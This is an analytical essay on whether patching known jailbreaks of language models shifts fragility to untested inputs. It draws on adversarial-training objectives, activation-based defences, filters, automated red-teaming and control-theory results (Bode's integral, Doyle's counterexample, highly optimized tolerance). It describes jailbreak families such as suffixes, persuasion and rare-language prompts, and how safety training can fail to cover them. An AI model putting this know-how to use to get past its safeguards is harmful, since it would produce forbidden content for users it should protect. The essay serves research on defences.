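# Does patching known jailbreaks shift fragility to unexamined inputs?

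## What is a jailbreak patch, and what would it mean for fragility to move?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce output that its safety training should prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, mentions one crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A patch is any change a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak, whether by training the model further, editing its internal workings or adding a filter around it.

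A patch's effect on untested inputs is harder to establish than its effect on the jailbreak that prompted it. The patch might make the model more robust on those inputs, make it less robust, or have no effect. The most pessimistic possibility is that a model has a fixed amount of fragility, which patches can only move from some inputs to others.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, to predict the probability of each possible next token. Reliable refusals come from a later stage, called post-training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of data for this stage. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a harmless response, which the model learns to imitate. Preference comparisons pair two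 responses to the same request with a label for the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make that response more likely, often by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers also mix in ordinary helpful conversation, because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless.

This training changes what a model tends to do more than what it can do. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 argument that fine-tuning puts only a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and a 2024 finding that the safety training then in use worked mostly by changing the first few tokens of the response. Those results concern older models, but they help explain why jailbreaks exist. The model still has the knowledge behind the forbidden answer, and the right input can elicit it.

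In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces hand-made jailbreaks to two causes. Some exploit competing objectives, setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others exploit mismatched generalisation, in which an input falls outside the safety training but within the model's abilities, so the model can answer the request and fails to refuse it. For example, a harmful question may be asked in a language that is rare in the training data. A patch built from examples can fail in the same way on inputs its examples don't cover.

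*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), formally describes a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker turns a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt, the model answers, and a human or automatic judge decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way, such as added suffixes (strings of text appended to the request), rephrasing, or persuasion over several turns of conversation. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output.

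A success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may know and how much effort they may use. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Effort matters because an attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

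### Retraining, internal edits and filters

Developers usually combine several kinds of patch. For example, xAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists safety training, system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), and input and output filters as separate safeguards.

Further training is among the most common defences that Xu and colleagues survey. It adds little computation when the model is in use, because the protection is in the parameters. But the model uses the same parameters for every input, so a patch made for one prompt can alter the response to any other, and could make it better or worse.

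Other patches act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Shah and colleagues describe representation rerouting, in which the developer finds a direction in activation space that corresponds to the presence of a jailbreak, then trains the model so that its activations no longer resemble that direction. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a vector extracted from a single class of jailbreaks also weakened jailbreaks of quite different classes. The researchers suggest that diverse jailbreaks may rely on a common internal mechanism, and found that effective ones noticeably reduced how strongly the model internally represented a prompt as harmful.

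A filter, usually a separate classifier, screens prompts or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful, without changing the model itself. Filters require extra computation and sometimes flag harmless requests. They also have weaknesses, and NIST warns that these may overlap with the model's, so a single input could get past both.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks found against it, usually over repeated rounds. In each round, the developer attacks the current model, adds the successful attacks to the training set with safe responses attached, and retrains. The method came from work on image classifiers.

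Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the objective in a form they credit to Mazeika and colleagues in 2024. With the signs rearranged, it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)\in D^{(h)}}\big[-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid z^{*})-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid z^{*})\big)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^{(u)}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

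$$\text{where}\quad p_\theta(y\mid z^{*})=\max_{z\in \mathcal{B}(x,y)}\,p_\theta(y\mid z)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Each entry in the safety dataset D<sup>(h)</sup> contains a harmful request x, the harmful response y that an attacker wants, and a safe response ỹ. The utility dataset D<sup>(u)</sup> contains ordinary instructions with good answers. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over a dataset. The search space 𝓑(x, y) is the set of rewritten versions of x that the attack can reach, and z<sup>∗</sup> is the member of that set most likely to make the model respond with y.

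In the second line, the "max", the attacker finds the prompt in 𝓑 most likely to draw out the harmful response. In the first line, the "min", the developer chooses parameters that make the safe response likely and the harmful one unlikely on that prompt, while keeping the answers to ordinary instructions good. Nobody can search 𝓑 completely, so the loop approximates this by training on the worst prompts that the attack happened to find.

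The objective has no term for harmful prompts outside 𝓑. If the search covers only suffixes, the objective doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to a persuasive conversation. Those responses may get better or worse without changing the training loss. Whether patching shifts fragility is largely a question about these unconstrained inputs.

Researchers have tried to make the search wider and do it with less computation. Continuous adversarial training, which Fu and Wang study, shifts the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens instead of searching for actual prompts. Each vector moves by at most a distance ε, in whatever direction does the most damage. Latent adversarial training does the same with activations deeper in the model. Both methods still have limits to what they cover. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing latent methods simulate too narrow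 a range of harmful behaviour, and that this limits their protection against the variety of real jailbreaks.

Automation has also sped up the loop. *ReSI* (2026) describes an earlier system, MART, which alternates between a model that writes attacks and a target model that trains on safe responses to them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which trains an attacking model and a population of defending models against one another, using about as much computation as the main reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The paper deals mostly with prompt injection (instructions that override those of the developer or user, often hidden in material the model reads), but its rationale also applies to jailbreaks. Collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model can overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to adaptive attacks,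 which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For the same reason, testers keep some attacks, called held-out attacks, out of training and use them only for testing.

### Four meanings of "shifting"

People who say that a patch has shifted a weakness may have any of four things in mind.

- **Negative transfer:** a patch against one attack family raises the success rate of another above its level before the patch. The model has become worse somewhere.
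- **No transfer:** the patch leaves the other family's success rate where it was. Positive transfer, by contrast, means that a patch against one family lowers the rate of another.
- **Attack displacement:** attackers move to weaknesses that already existed, while the model is no weaker there than before. The change is in the attackers' behaviour.
- **New errors on harmless inputs:** the patched model makes mistakes on innocent requests. The usual one is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

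An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a developer tests a model against four attack families, patches it against suffix attacks, and tests it again.

| Attack family | Success rate before (%) | Success rate after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffixes (target of the patch) | 60 | 5 | −55 |
| Rephrasing | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Multi-turn persuasion | 50 | 50 | 0 |
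| Rare languages | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Average of the four | 42.5 | 28.75 | −13.75 |
| Best available attack | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The patch shows positive transfer to rephrasing, no transfer to persuasion, and negative transfer to rare languages. A developer could truthfully report that it cut successful attacks by more than nine-tenths for suffixes, by about a third on average, or by a sixth for the best available attack, even though it also made the model almost twice as easy to break in a rare language.

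The average gives the success rate of an attacker who picks a family at random. It works for comparing two models against many unskilled users, provided those users' attacks are spread evenly across families. It is a poor guide to damage because a large gain in one row can outweigh a loss in another. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning safety training improved robustness unevenly across harm categories, with the largest gains in expert advice and disinformation.

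The maximum matters most to a capable attacker, and it has hardly moved. It reflects only the attacks people have tried, so the true maximum after the patch is at least 50 per cent and may be higher. Shah and colleagues, following the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, note that for text it is unclear how one would check that a model was robust, because finding the worst input is a very hard search problem.

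We can only tell whether the patch did harm by looking at each row separately. Xu and colleagues define a defence success rate as the fall in attack success divided by the original rate, and interpret 0 as no effect and 1 as complete prevention. Their formula gives −0.75 for the rare-language row, which means attack success rose to 1.75 times its original rate. Negative values indicate negative transfer, and pooling the families before applying the formula hides them.

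The table does not show displacement, because displacement depends on who attacks and how. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, all with suffixes, and 600 succeed. If they carried on unchanged after the patch, only 50 would succeed. If they all switched to persuasion, 500 would succeed, and the developer's incident log would show successful persuasion attacks rising from none to 500 a month. This would look like a new weakness, although the model was just as weak against persuasion before the patch. If they switched to rare languages instead, 350 would succeed, 200 because of the old weakness and 150 because of damage done by the patch. Only measuring the same attack before and after the patch can separate existing weaknesses from new damage.

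The table also leaves out harmless requests, so it doesn't rule out that all four rows fell to zero because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests too, such as help with chemistry homework.

### The conservation claim

The conservation claim is the claim that total fragility is fixed, so that reducing it in one place must raise it in another. It is much stronger than the observation that patches sometimes backfire, and testing it requires saying what the total is a total of. Let X be a set of inputs and let s be a system, meaning a model with any filters around it. Let f<sub>s</sub>(x) be the probability that the system gives forbidden output on input x, and let w(x) be the weight given to that input, with all the weights adding up to 1. Total fragility is then

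$$F(s)=\sum_{x\in X} w(x)\,f_s(x)$$

and the claim is that F has the same value before and after any patch. Control theory contains a theorem of this general form, the Bode integral, in which frequencies of disturbance take the place of inputs and the mathematics itself supplies the weighting. For language models somebody has to choose both X and w, and the answer depends on the choice.

With equal weights, the total in the table falls from 42.5 to 28.75, so the patch did not conserve fragility. If suffixes instead get a weight of 15 per cent, rephrasing 5, persuasion 20 and rare languages 60, the same measurements give a total of 33 both before and after the patch, which is perfect conservation. Whenever one family improves and another gets worse, some set of weights will leave the total unchanged, so a weighting chosen after the results are in cannot show whether fragility was conserved.

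There is also no neutral way to weight prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of just twenty tokens. Weighting them equally would put nearly all the weight on gibberish that no one will ever type. Weighting them by actual use would confuse displacement with a change in the model, because attackers change what they type in response to the patch and this would change F.

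X has to stay fixed for a similar reason. Suppose somebody discovers a fifth family a month after the patch, and it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it would have succeeded just as often before the patch, no fragility has moved, but someone comparing the old list of four with the new list of five would see the total rise.

Even with X and w fixed, the claim fails if it covers every possible patch, because a system that refuses everything has a total fragility of zero. Such a system is useless, but the claim also fails if it is restricted to patches that preserve usefulness. Suppose a filter blocks one exact string of nonsense characters, a known jailbreak that no innocent user would ever send. The filter removes that input's share of the total without measurably reducing usefulness. It cannot raise the success rate of any other input, since the model behind it is unchanged and the filter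 can only block. Total fragility therefore falls by a tiny amount, which strict conservation does not permit.

The remaining claim is about patches that alter the model itself, where changing the response to one input can change the responses to others because they share parameters. Defenders of the claim may also want to count over-refusals as fragility. This is reasonable, but it requires deciding, before anyone looks at the results, how much a refused homework question counts relative to a disclosed weapon recipe.

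To support this narrower claim, testers would have to choose the inputs and weights in advance, apply many different patches, and find that the total stayed the same each time, with larger gains on the target matched by larger losses elsewhere. A single case of negative transfer would not be enough, since the table contains one and its equal-weighted total still fell by almost a third. It would also not be enough to find that a patched model is robust yet fragile, meaning resistant to the disturbances it was designed for and highly sensitive to others. The patched model in the table fits that description fairly well, at 5 per cent for suffixes and 50 per cent for persuasion, but it was already sensitive to persuasion before the patch.

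Evidence against conservation is easier to find in principle, because the claim covers every patch. A single patch would refute it for a chosen set of attacks and weighting if it changed the model, lowered the success rate across a broad set of held-out attacks, raised it nowhere in the chosen set, and didn't affect responses to harmless requests. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports transfer between dissimilar classes of jailbreak, which is some evidence against conservation.

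A defender of conservation can always answer that the missing fragility went to inputs outside the test, but this implies a specific amount. With equal weights, the four families in the table lost a total of 55 points, so one or more untested families would have to have risen by a total of 55 points to restore the balance. Each time testers measure another family before and after the patch and find no such rise, there are fewer places where it could be.

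## What does control theory prove about conserved fragility?

The idea that fragility can only move has a precedent in engineering. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a theorem showing that, under specific conditions, a system that corrects its own errors can suppress some disturbances only by amplifying others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. The theorem is exact when its conditions hold, but the unavoidable amplification can be anything from negligible to disastrous.

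### Feedback and sensitivity

A feedback system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct itself. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed and opens the throttle when a hill slows the car. Engineers call what they want to control (here the car) the plant, and they call the device that works out the correction the controller.

Now suppose the road rises and falls in regular waves, so that the disturbance has a single frequency, ω. Engineers measure ω in radians per second (rad/s), and one full cycle per second is about 6.28 rad/s. The loop transfer function, L, describes what happens to a wave of that frequency on one trip round the loop, through the controller and the plant: how much it grows or shrinks, and how late it returns. If d is the disturbance and y is the error that remains in the output, the loop subtracts Ly from the disturbance. So y = d − Ly,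 and the ratio of y to d is

$$S=\frac{1}{1+L}$$

This is the sensitivity function, which Chen's lecture slides, *Essentials of Control Systems*, use to measure how well a loop attenuates disturbances. If |S|, the size of S, is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback cuts disturbances there to a tenth. If it is 1, feedback makes no difference, and if it is 2, feedback doubles them.

Feedback amplifies a disturbance when the correction comes too late. If the throttle lags half a cycle behind the road, it opens just as the car starts downhill. The worst case is L = −1, where S becomes infinite.

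### Bode's integral

L is normally a ratio of two polynomials in a complex variable s, which equals jω for a wave of frequency ω (j is the square root of −1). The roots of the denominator are the poles of L, and the roots of the numerator are its zeros. A pole p with a positive real part is unstable, meaning that without correction a small error grows like e<sup>pt</sup> over time t. For example, a stick balanced upright on a fingertip has an unstable pole.

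Suppose that the closed loop is stable, that L has no unstable poles, and that L has at least two more poles than zeros. Then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts. On a plot of ln|S| against frequency, the area of improvement therefore equals the area of deterioration, and this is true of every controller that keeps the loop stable. If L has unstable poles p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the total becomes positive:

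$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k)$$

Here Re(p<sub>k</sub>) is the real part of each unstable pole. The deterioration must now exceed the improvement, by a larger margin when the plant diverges faster.

The proof relies on a fact from complex analysis: the integral of a well-behaved function round a closed path is zero. *Lecture 16* of an MIT course (Frazzoli, 2011) uses a path that runs up the imaginary axis, where s = jω, and returns along a large semicircle of radius R through the right half of the complex plane. When L and the closed loop are both stable, S has no poles or zeros inside this path, so its logarithm is well behaved there and the integral of that logarithm round the path is zero.

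The semicircle's contribution vanishes as its radius R grows. Far from the origin, L is roughly a/s<sup>n</sup>, where a is a constant and n is the number of excess poles, and ln S is roughly −L. The semicircle has length πR, so its contribution is at most about π|a|/R<sup>n−1</sup>, which shrinks to zero if n is 2 or more. The integral along the imaginary axis must then be zero. Since |S| is the same at ω and −ω, the integral of ln |S| over positive frequencies is also zero.

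This argument fails when there is an unstable pole p, because S is zero at p and log S is infinite there. Dividing S by (s − p)/(s + p) removes the zero. For a real p, this doesn't change |S| on the imaginary axis, because every point there is equally far from p and −p. But it adds about 2p/s to log S on the semicircle, and the integral of this term doesn't vanish as the semicircle grows, which gives the extra πp.

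The result depends on the condition on excess poles. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) works through the case L = (s + 1)/s², which has two poles and one zero. The integral is −π/2, so this loop suppresses more than it amplifies. With equal numbers of poles and zeros, a loop may not amplify at any frequency. For example, if a loop multiplied every error by 9, instantly and at all frequencies, |S| would be 1/10 everywhere.

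Chen points out that the response of practical mechanical systems usually falls off quickly at high frequencies. A motor, for example, commonly takes a force as its input and produces a position, and mass takes time to move. The waterbed effect therefore depends on this physical fact as well as on the mathematics.

### How thinly can the amplification spread?

Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances tenfold between 0 and 1 rad/s. In that band, ln|S| is ln 0.1, or −2.303, and the width is 1, so the area under ln|S| at higher frequencies must be +2.303. If the designer spreads this area over the band from 1 to 10 rad/s, ln|S| averages 2.303/9, or 0.256, an amplification of about 1.29. If the designer confines it to the band from 1 to 2 rad/s, the amplification is tenfold. An unstable pole at 1 adds π, or 3.142, to the required area.

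| Band that takes all the amplification | Average amplification, stable L | Average amplification, unstable pole at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 rad/s | 10 | 231 |
| 1 to 10 rad/s | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 1 to 100 rad/s | 1.02 | 1.06 |

These are geometric averages because the theorem adds up logarithms. The conserved total is the same down each column, even though the first row describes a useless machine and the last describes a very good one.

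*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, presents Bode's integrals as conservation laws. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who moves dirt around without getting rid of any. He argues that the law constrains real designs, against theorists who thought it hardly mattered because the dirt could be spread in a very thin layer over infinitely many frequencies. A thin layer requires L to take precisely the right values over a very wide band, and physical systems don't behave that predictably at high frequencies, because structures flex, actuators lag and computers sample at a limited rate. Nearly all the dirt therefore has to fit below what Stein calls the available bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed.

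Digital controllers act at regular intervals, so the range of frequencies available to them is finite. In a companion paper, also from 2019, Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove that the integral over this finite range is again zero for a stable L. A designer who wants a tenfold cut over one-tenth of the range must therefore accept an average amplification of 1.29 over the other nine-tenths.

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. It had an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, and Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s. The integral implied that good performance up to 3 rad/s would come with a peak amplification of at least about 1.7, which was too high for the usual military requirements. These included a phase margin, the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, of 45 degrees. Stein's best design reached 35. Several teams had long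 searched for a controller that would meet the requirements, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed them.

Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis for NASA with more detailed models. Grauer computed the integral for three versions of one X-29 control loop and got 9.5872 each time, as the theorem requires. Adding sensor and filter dynamics lowered the effective bandwidth from about 25 rad/s to 16 and raised the peak amplification. Adding an element that compensates for lag then raised the bandwidth to 40 and lowered the peak. Stein's figure of 40 was right, but it depended partly on the controller, not just the hardware. Grauer found Stein's method useful for insight but too imprecise to set accurate design limits. So even for aircraft, the theorem fixes the integral, but predicting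 the peak amplification requires an engineering estimate of the bandwidth.

### Balancing a stick

Stick balancing shows the same limit. A long stick is fairly easy to balance on a fingertip, a short one is harder, and a pencil is nearly impossible. If all the mass is at the top of a stick of length ℓ, the unstable pole is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a shorter stick falls faster.

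Stein assumes that a person can react usefully to movements of up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s. If the person spreads the amplification evenly below that limit, it must be at least e<sup>πp/12.6</sup>. This is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At such high values, small imperfections in the person's movements can make the loop unstable. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

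Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, add reaction time and eyesight. They study T = 1 − S, which describes how strongly errors in what the person sees get into the stick's movement. Their lower bound on the worst amplification is

$$\max_\omega |T(j\omega)| \;\ge\; e^{\tau p}\left|\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right|$$

where τ is the delay between seeing and moving, and q is a zero of the plant that depends on where the person looks. The second factor disappears if the person looks at the top of the stick. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a one-metre stick and the masses Leong and Doyle use for the arm and stick, the bound is about 2.6 for someone looking at the top and about 16 for someone looking halfway down.

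This bound holds for every controller, so no amount of skill can beat it. But a person can lower the bound by looking higher up the stick or using a longer one, because either change alters the plant (the system being controlled). The bound is fixed only for a given plant.

### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

Control theory has another famous result about fragility, which people sometimes confuse with the first. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers had high hopes for controllers that minimise a penalty, usually a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. If the controller can observe the plant's whole state exactly, the optimal design is very robust. Recht's *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), a post from a graduate course on feedback and learning, gives the classic guarantee that the loop stays stable if the plant responds half as strongly as the designer assumed, or any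 amount more strongly than assumed.

Real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements. For a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the optimal solution is called LQG, and it combines the optimal controller with an optimal filter for the measurements. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin.

Doyle's plant has only two state variables. Let m be the plant's true gain (the strength of its response) divided by the gain the designer assumed, so that m = 1 means the assumption was right. Let f be a number that grows with the weight the designer puts on errors, and d one that grows with the assumed noise in the plant. The loop can be stable only if

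$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}$$

If d and f are both 100, the upper limit is 1.0001. A plant that responds 0.02 per cent more strongly than expected then makes the loop unstable, even though the controller is the best possible for the plant and noise the designer assumed. Increasing d and f further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

Doyle's counterexample is not a conservation law, because it doesn't show that any total stays constant. Bode's integral is an equation that holds for every controller in its class, whereas Doyle's counterexample only rules out a universal guarantee of good margins. Many individual LQG controllers do have good margins, and designers can check each one. Doyle suggested that designers might recover some robustness by making the filter less than optimal, for example by designing it for fictitious extra noise. This sacrifices some performance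 under the noise they expect, but no theorem establishes that the loss equals the gain.

Doyle's result still bears on patches because it shows that a system can be ideal for the conditions its designer specified and yet fail under a tiny change that the designer left out. Designing for robustness does not always prevent this. Keel and Bhattacharyya's *Robust, fragile or optimal?* (1997) gives examples of controllers designed with several standard robust methods that became unstable after extremely small changes to their own coefficients.

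Recht gives a simple example of a system with two or more interacting loops. If the uncertainty scales every channel by the same amount, the system tolerates an error of size 2. If the errors can also couple the channels together, the same system tolerates only 0.004, five hundred times less. Each number is correct for its own set of allowed errors, the equivalent of a threat model. The system had both weaknesses from the beginning, so fragility did not move from one to the other. An engineer who tested only the uniform errors would have missed the larger weakness.

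### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

In another post, *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht contrasts AI researchers, who tend to build things and patch bugs as they come, with control theorists, who want the mathematics of safety first. Recht finds both approaches unsatisfactory and argues that real robustness comes mostly from years of engineering work in simulation and pilot programmes. None of this establishes a Bode-type limit for learned systems, and nobody appears to have derived one for a language model. Anyone applying the waterbed effect to jailbreaks has to check whether its assumptions carry over.

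Bode's theorem applies only to a closed loop that compares its output with a target and subtracts the error. A language model feeds each token it writes back in as part of the input for the next, but it has no target to compare its output with. The cycle of attacking and retraining a model is also a kind of loop, with the developer as the controller, but nobody has written down an L for it. A filter that blocks prompts before they reach the model forms no loop, so there is no S for the integral to constrain.

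The loop must also be linear and time-invariant. Time invariance is the smaller problem, since a model's parameters don't change between updates. Linearity means that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each, and suffix attacks show that models badly violate this. A model may refuse a harmful request and give no meaningful response to a string of nonsense characters, yet comply with the request when the string is added to it. In a linear loop, a wave at 1 rad/s comes out as a wave at 1 rad/s, so an engineer can add up the gains and losses at each frequency. Without linearity, there are no separate frequencies to trade against one another.

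Aircraft aren't linear either, but engineers apply the theorem to them by approximating their behavior as linear near particular flight conditions. For the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft, NASA's team did this at 1,303 combinations of speed, altitude, weight and other settings. Researchers can similarly approximate a language model near one prompt, using the continuous vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. But the approximation would cover only small changes to that prompt, whereas the worry about patches is that fixing one attack family weakens the model against a very different one. *Small World Models* (2026), also by Recht, describes control engineering as assuming a reasonably reliable and reasonably simple system, and a language model's response to arbitrary text is not simple in this sense.

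Even with a suitable feedback loop, a conservation result for prompts would require a rule for how much each prompt counts toward total fragility. Bode's theorem gives equal weight to frequency bands of equal width, but prompts have no such natural weighting.

The quantity that Bode's theorem conserves is also logarithmic, which makes the theorem hard to apply to attack success rates, because |S| can rise without limit but a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose a patch to the invented model, which has success rates of 60, 40, 50 and 20 per cent for four attack families, cuts the 60 to 2. With equal weights, keeping the total of the logarithms constant would require a combined thirtyfold increase in the other three rates. Even if all three rose to 100 per cent, the combined increase would be only 25-fold, so the patch must lower the total over those four families. If the patch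 cut the first family's rate to zero, no finite increase could balance it.

There is also the question of what stays fixed. Bode's total is the same for every stabilising controller as long as the loop's unstable poles are the same. Further training changes the language model itself, which is more like picking up a longer stick than balancing the same stick with more skill. (A loop without unstable poles has a total of zero whatever the plant, so this difference matters only for the unstable case.)

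Even if some conservation law held for language models, patching could still be worthwhile, because the law would not determine where the fragility went. A control engineer can put amplification at frequencies where disturbances rarely occur. Moving fragility to rare inputs works less well against attackers, because they look for the weakest input. Ordinary users would not type strings of nonsense, so a weakness there would rarely cause accidents, but attackers already search such strings. Spreading the fragility thinly across many inputs would help against both accidents and attacks. If a control loop amplified disturbances by a factor of only 1.02 at every frequency outside the protected band, an adversary who chose the worst frequency would make the disturbance only 2 per cent larger.

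Whether training could spread the fragility added by a patch thinly across other inputs would depend on a counterpart to Stein's available bandwidth, a limit on how widely and evenly training can distribute that fragility. The model's shared parameters can spread a patch's benefits as well as its harms, and nobody has shown that they keep total fragility constant.

Bode's integrals are theorems about linear feedback loops, so they have no direct consequences for jailbreaks. They prove that a system can have a fixed total of fragility, so the conservation claim is not absurd in principle. The other lessons are analogies that need experimental support. One is to measure fragility outside the range that a patch was meant to improve. Another is to measure the peak as well as the total, since Grauer's three control loops had identical totals but different peaks.

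Recht goes further in *Structured Uncertainties*, arguing that if a robustness problem appears in simple linear systems, we shouldn't just hope it is absent from harder nonlinear ones. This is sensible general advice about fragility, and Doyle's counterexample is a good reason to test a patched model on conditions its developers did not plan for. But Recht's argument does not support the claim that fragility is conserved, because a nonlinear system can have the same kinds of weakness as a linear one without obeying the same equation. To establish a conservation law for language models, someone would have to find a quantity that training cannot change and prove that it limits robustness across inputs. The trade-offs proved for classifiers are a more promising place to look, since they don't require a feedback loop.

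## Why are complex systems often robust yet fragile?

Bode's theorem applies only to feedback loops, but many systems with no obvious loop also cope well with familiar disturbances and badly with others. Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who found the LQG counterexample, offered a general explanation they called highly optimized tolerance (HOT). When designers or natural selection tune a system to perform well under its usual disturbances, it tends to become very sensitive to design flaws and to disturbances it wasn't tuned for.

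Patching a language model against known jailbreaks tunes it against a list of expected attacks. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT), a theory of systems tuned in this way, has mathematical models simple enough to work through by hand, and in some of them protection moves from one place to another.

### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a toy forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or stands empty. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees, and the whole cluster burns. The yield Y is the share of sites that still have trees afterwards, averaged over the possible sparks:

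$$Y=\rho-\langle \ell\rangle$$

Here ρ is the share of sites planted and ⟨ℓ⟩ is the average share burnt.

If a forester plants trees at random on a large grid, the yield rises with density until about 59 per cent of the sites have trees. Above that density, a single connected cluster of trees spans the grid, one spark can burn most of the forest, and planting more trees lowers the yield. The forester can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks.

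The best place for the firebreaks depends on where sparks fall. A designer who knew the exact site of the next spark would leave that one site empty. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best design would be a set of equal cells. Carlson and Doyle mostly study the case in between, where sparks fall mainly near one corner. Starting from an empty grid, they add trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. The resulting forest has small cells where sparks are common, large cells where they are rare, and a yield above 0.9.

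Carlson and Doyle find that a forest tuned to a bell-shaped distribution of sparks loses its protection when sparks fall evenly, and larger fires become more frequent than smaller ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire through to the next cell. Neither change much affects the pattern of fires in a random forest.

This comparison measures sensitivity, and a more sensitive system can still perform better. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tuned forest yields 0.9 with the expected sparks and 0.7 after the sparks move, while a random forest yields 0.5 in both cases. The tuned forest loses more but still has the higher yield, so the forest model does not in general imply negative transfer.

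### Hares and tortoises

In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) replaced the designer with natural selection. They began with 1,000 random 16-by-16 lattices, half of them "hares" and half "tortoises". In each generation every lattice had two offspring, and mutation changed on average one site in one of them. Sparks fell mostly in the upper left corner and became exponentially rarer towards the lower right.

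The two types differed only in how the simulation scored them. A hare's fitness was its yield after a single spark, the same one for all hares in that generation. A tortoise's fitness was its average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by their probabilities. The simulation removed any lattice with a yield below 0.4, then discarded the least fit until 1,000 remained. It always kept the best 50 of each type.

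Both types evolved tidy firebreaks in the upper left. The tortoises also kept a diagonal firebreak nearer the lower right, which left them with fewer trees. The hares lost their protection there because, during the long stretches without a spark in that corner, hares with more trees outcompeted hares with a firebreak. Most of the time, hares held nearly all the places and tortoises held only their guaranteed 50. When a spark landed in the lower right, the hares' yields dropped below 0.4 and their numbers fell to 50. The tortoises survived and multiplied, but once the community was full again, the hares reduced them to 50.

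When Zhou and colleagues removed the guaranteed places, one type took over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. Tortoise populations then lasted indefinitely, while hare populations eventually died out from a single rare spark.

Unlike the original forest, this model includes a loss of protection. Selection removed firebreaks in the quiet corner because they had a drawback and the scoring rarely tested them. A developer who judged each new version of a model only on last month's jailbreaks would be selecting in the way that produced hares. Rerunning every attack ever collected would be closer to the tortoises' scoring, although the tortoises' scores used the true probability of every spark, and no developer knows the equivalent for attacks.

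In another variant, Zhou and colleagues put lattices in habitats with different patterns of sparks. Where sparks fell evenly, lattices evolved a roughly uniform grid of firebreaks and almost never suffered a large extinction. Where sparks were concentrated, specialists took over, but eventually a rare spark wiped them out. Generalists that had migrated in then flourished, and their descendants slowly became specialists too.

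Other models of evolution give conflicting results on whether variety prevents this. *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes* (2019) reports that cycling a population through related environments can make fit generalists much more likely than a constant environment does. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* finds that specialist mutations can keep a large advantage even when the environment fluctuates at random. Varying the challenges may therefore not be enough, and the outcome depends on how the environments are related and how readily specialist mutations arise.

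### Two hazards and one budget

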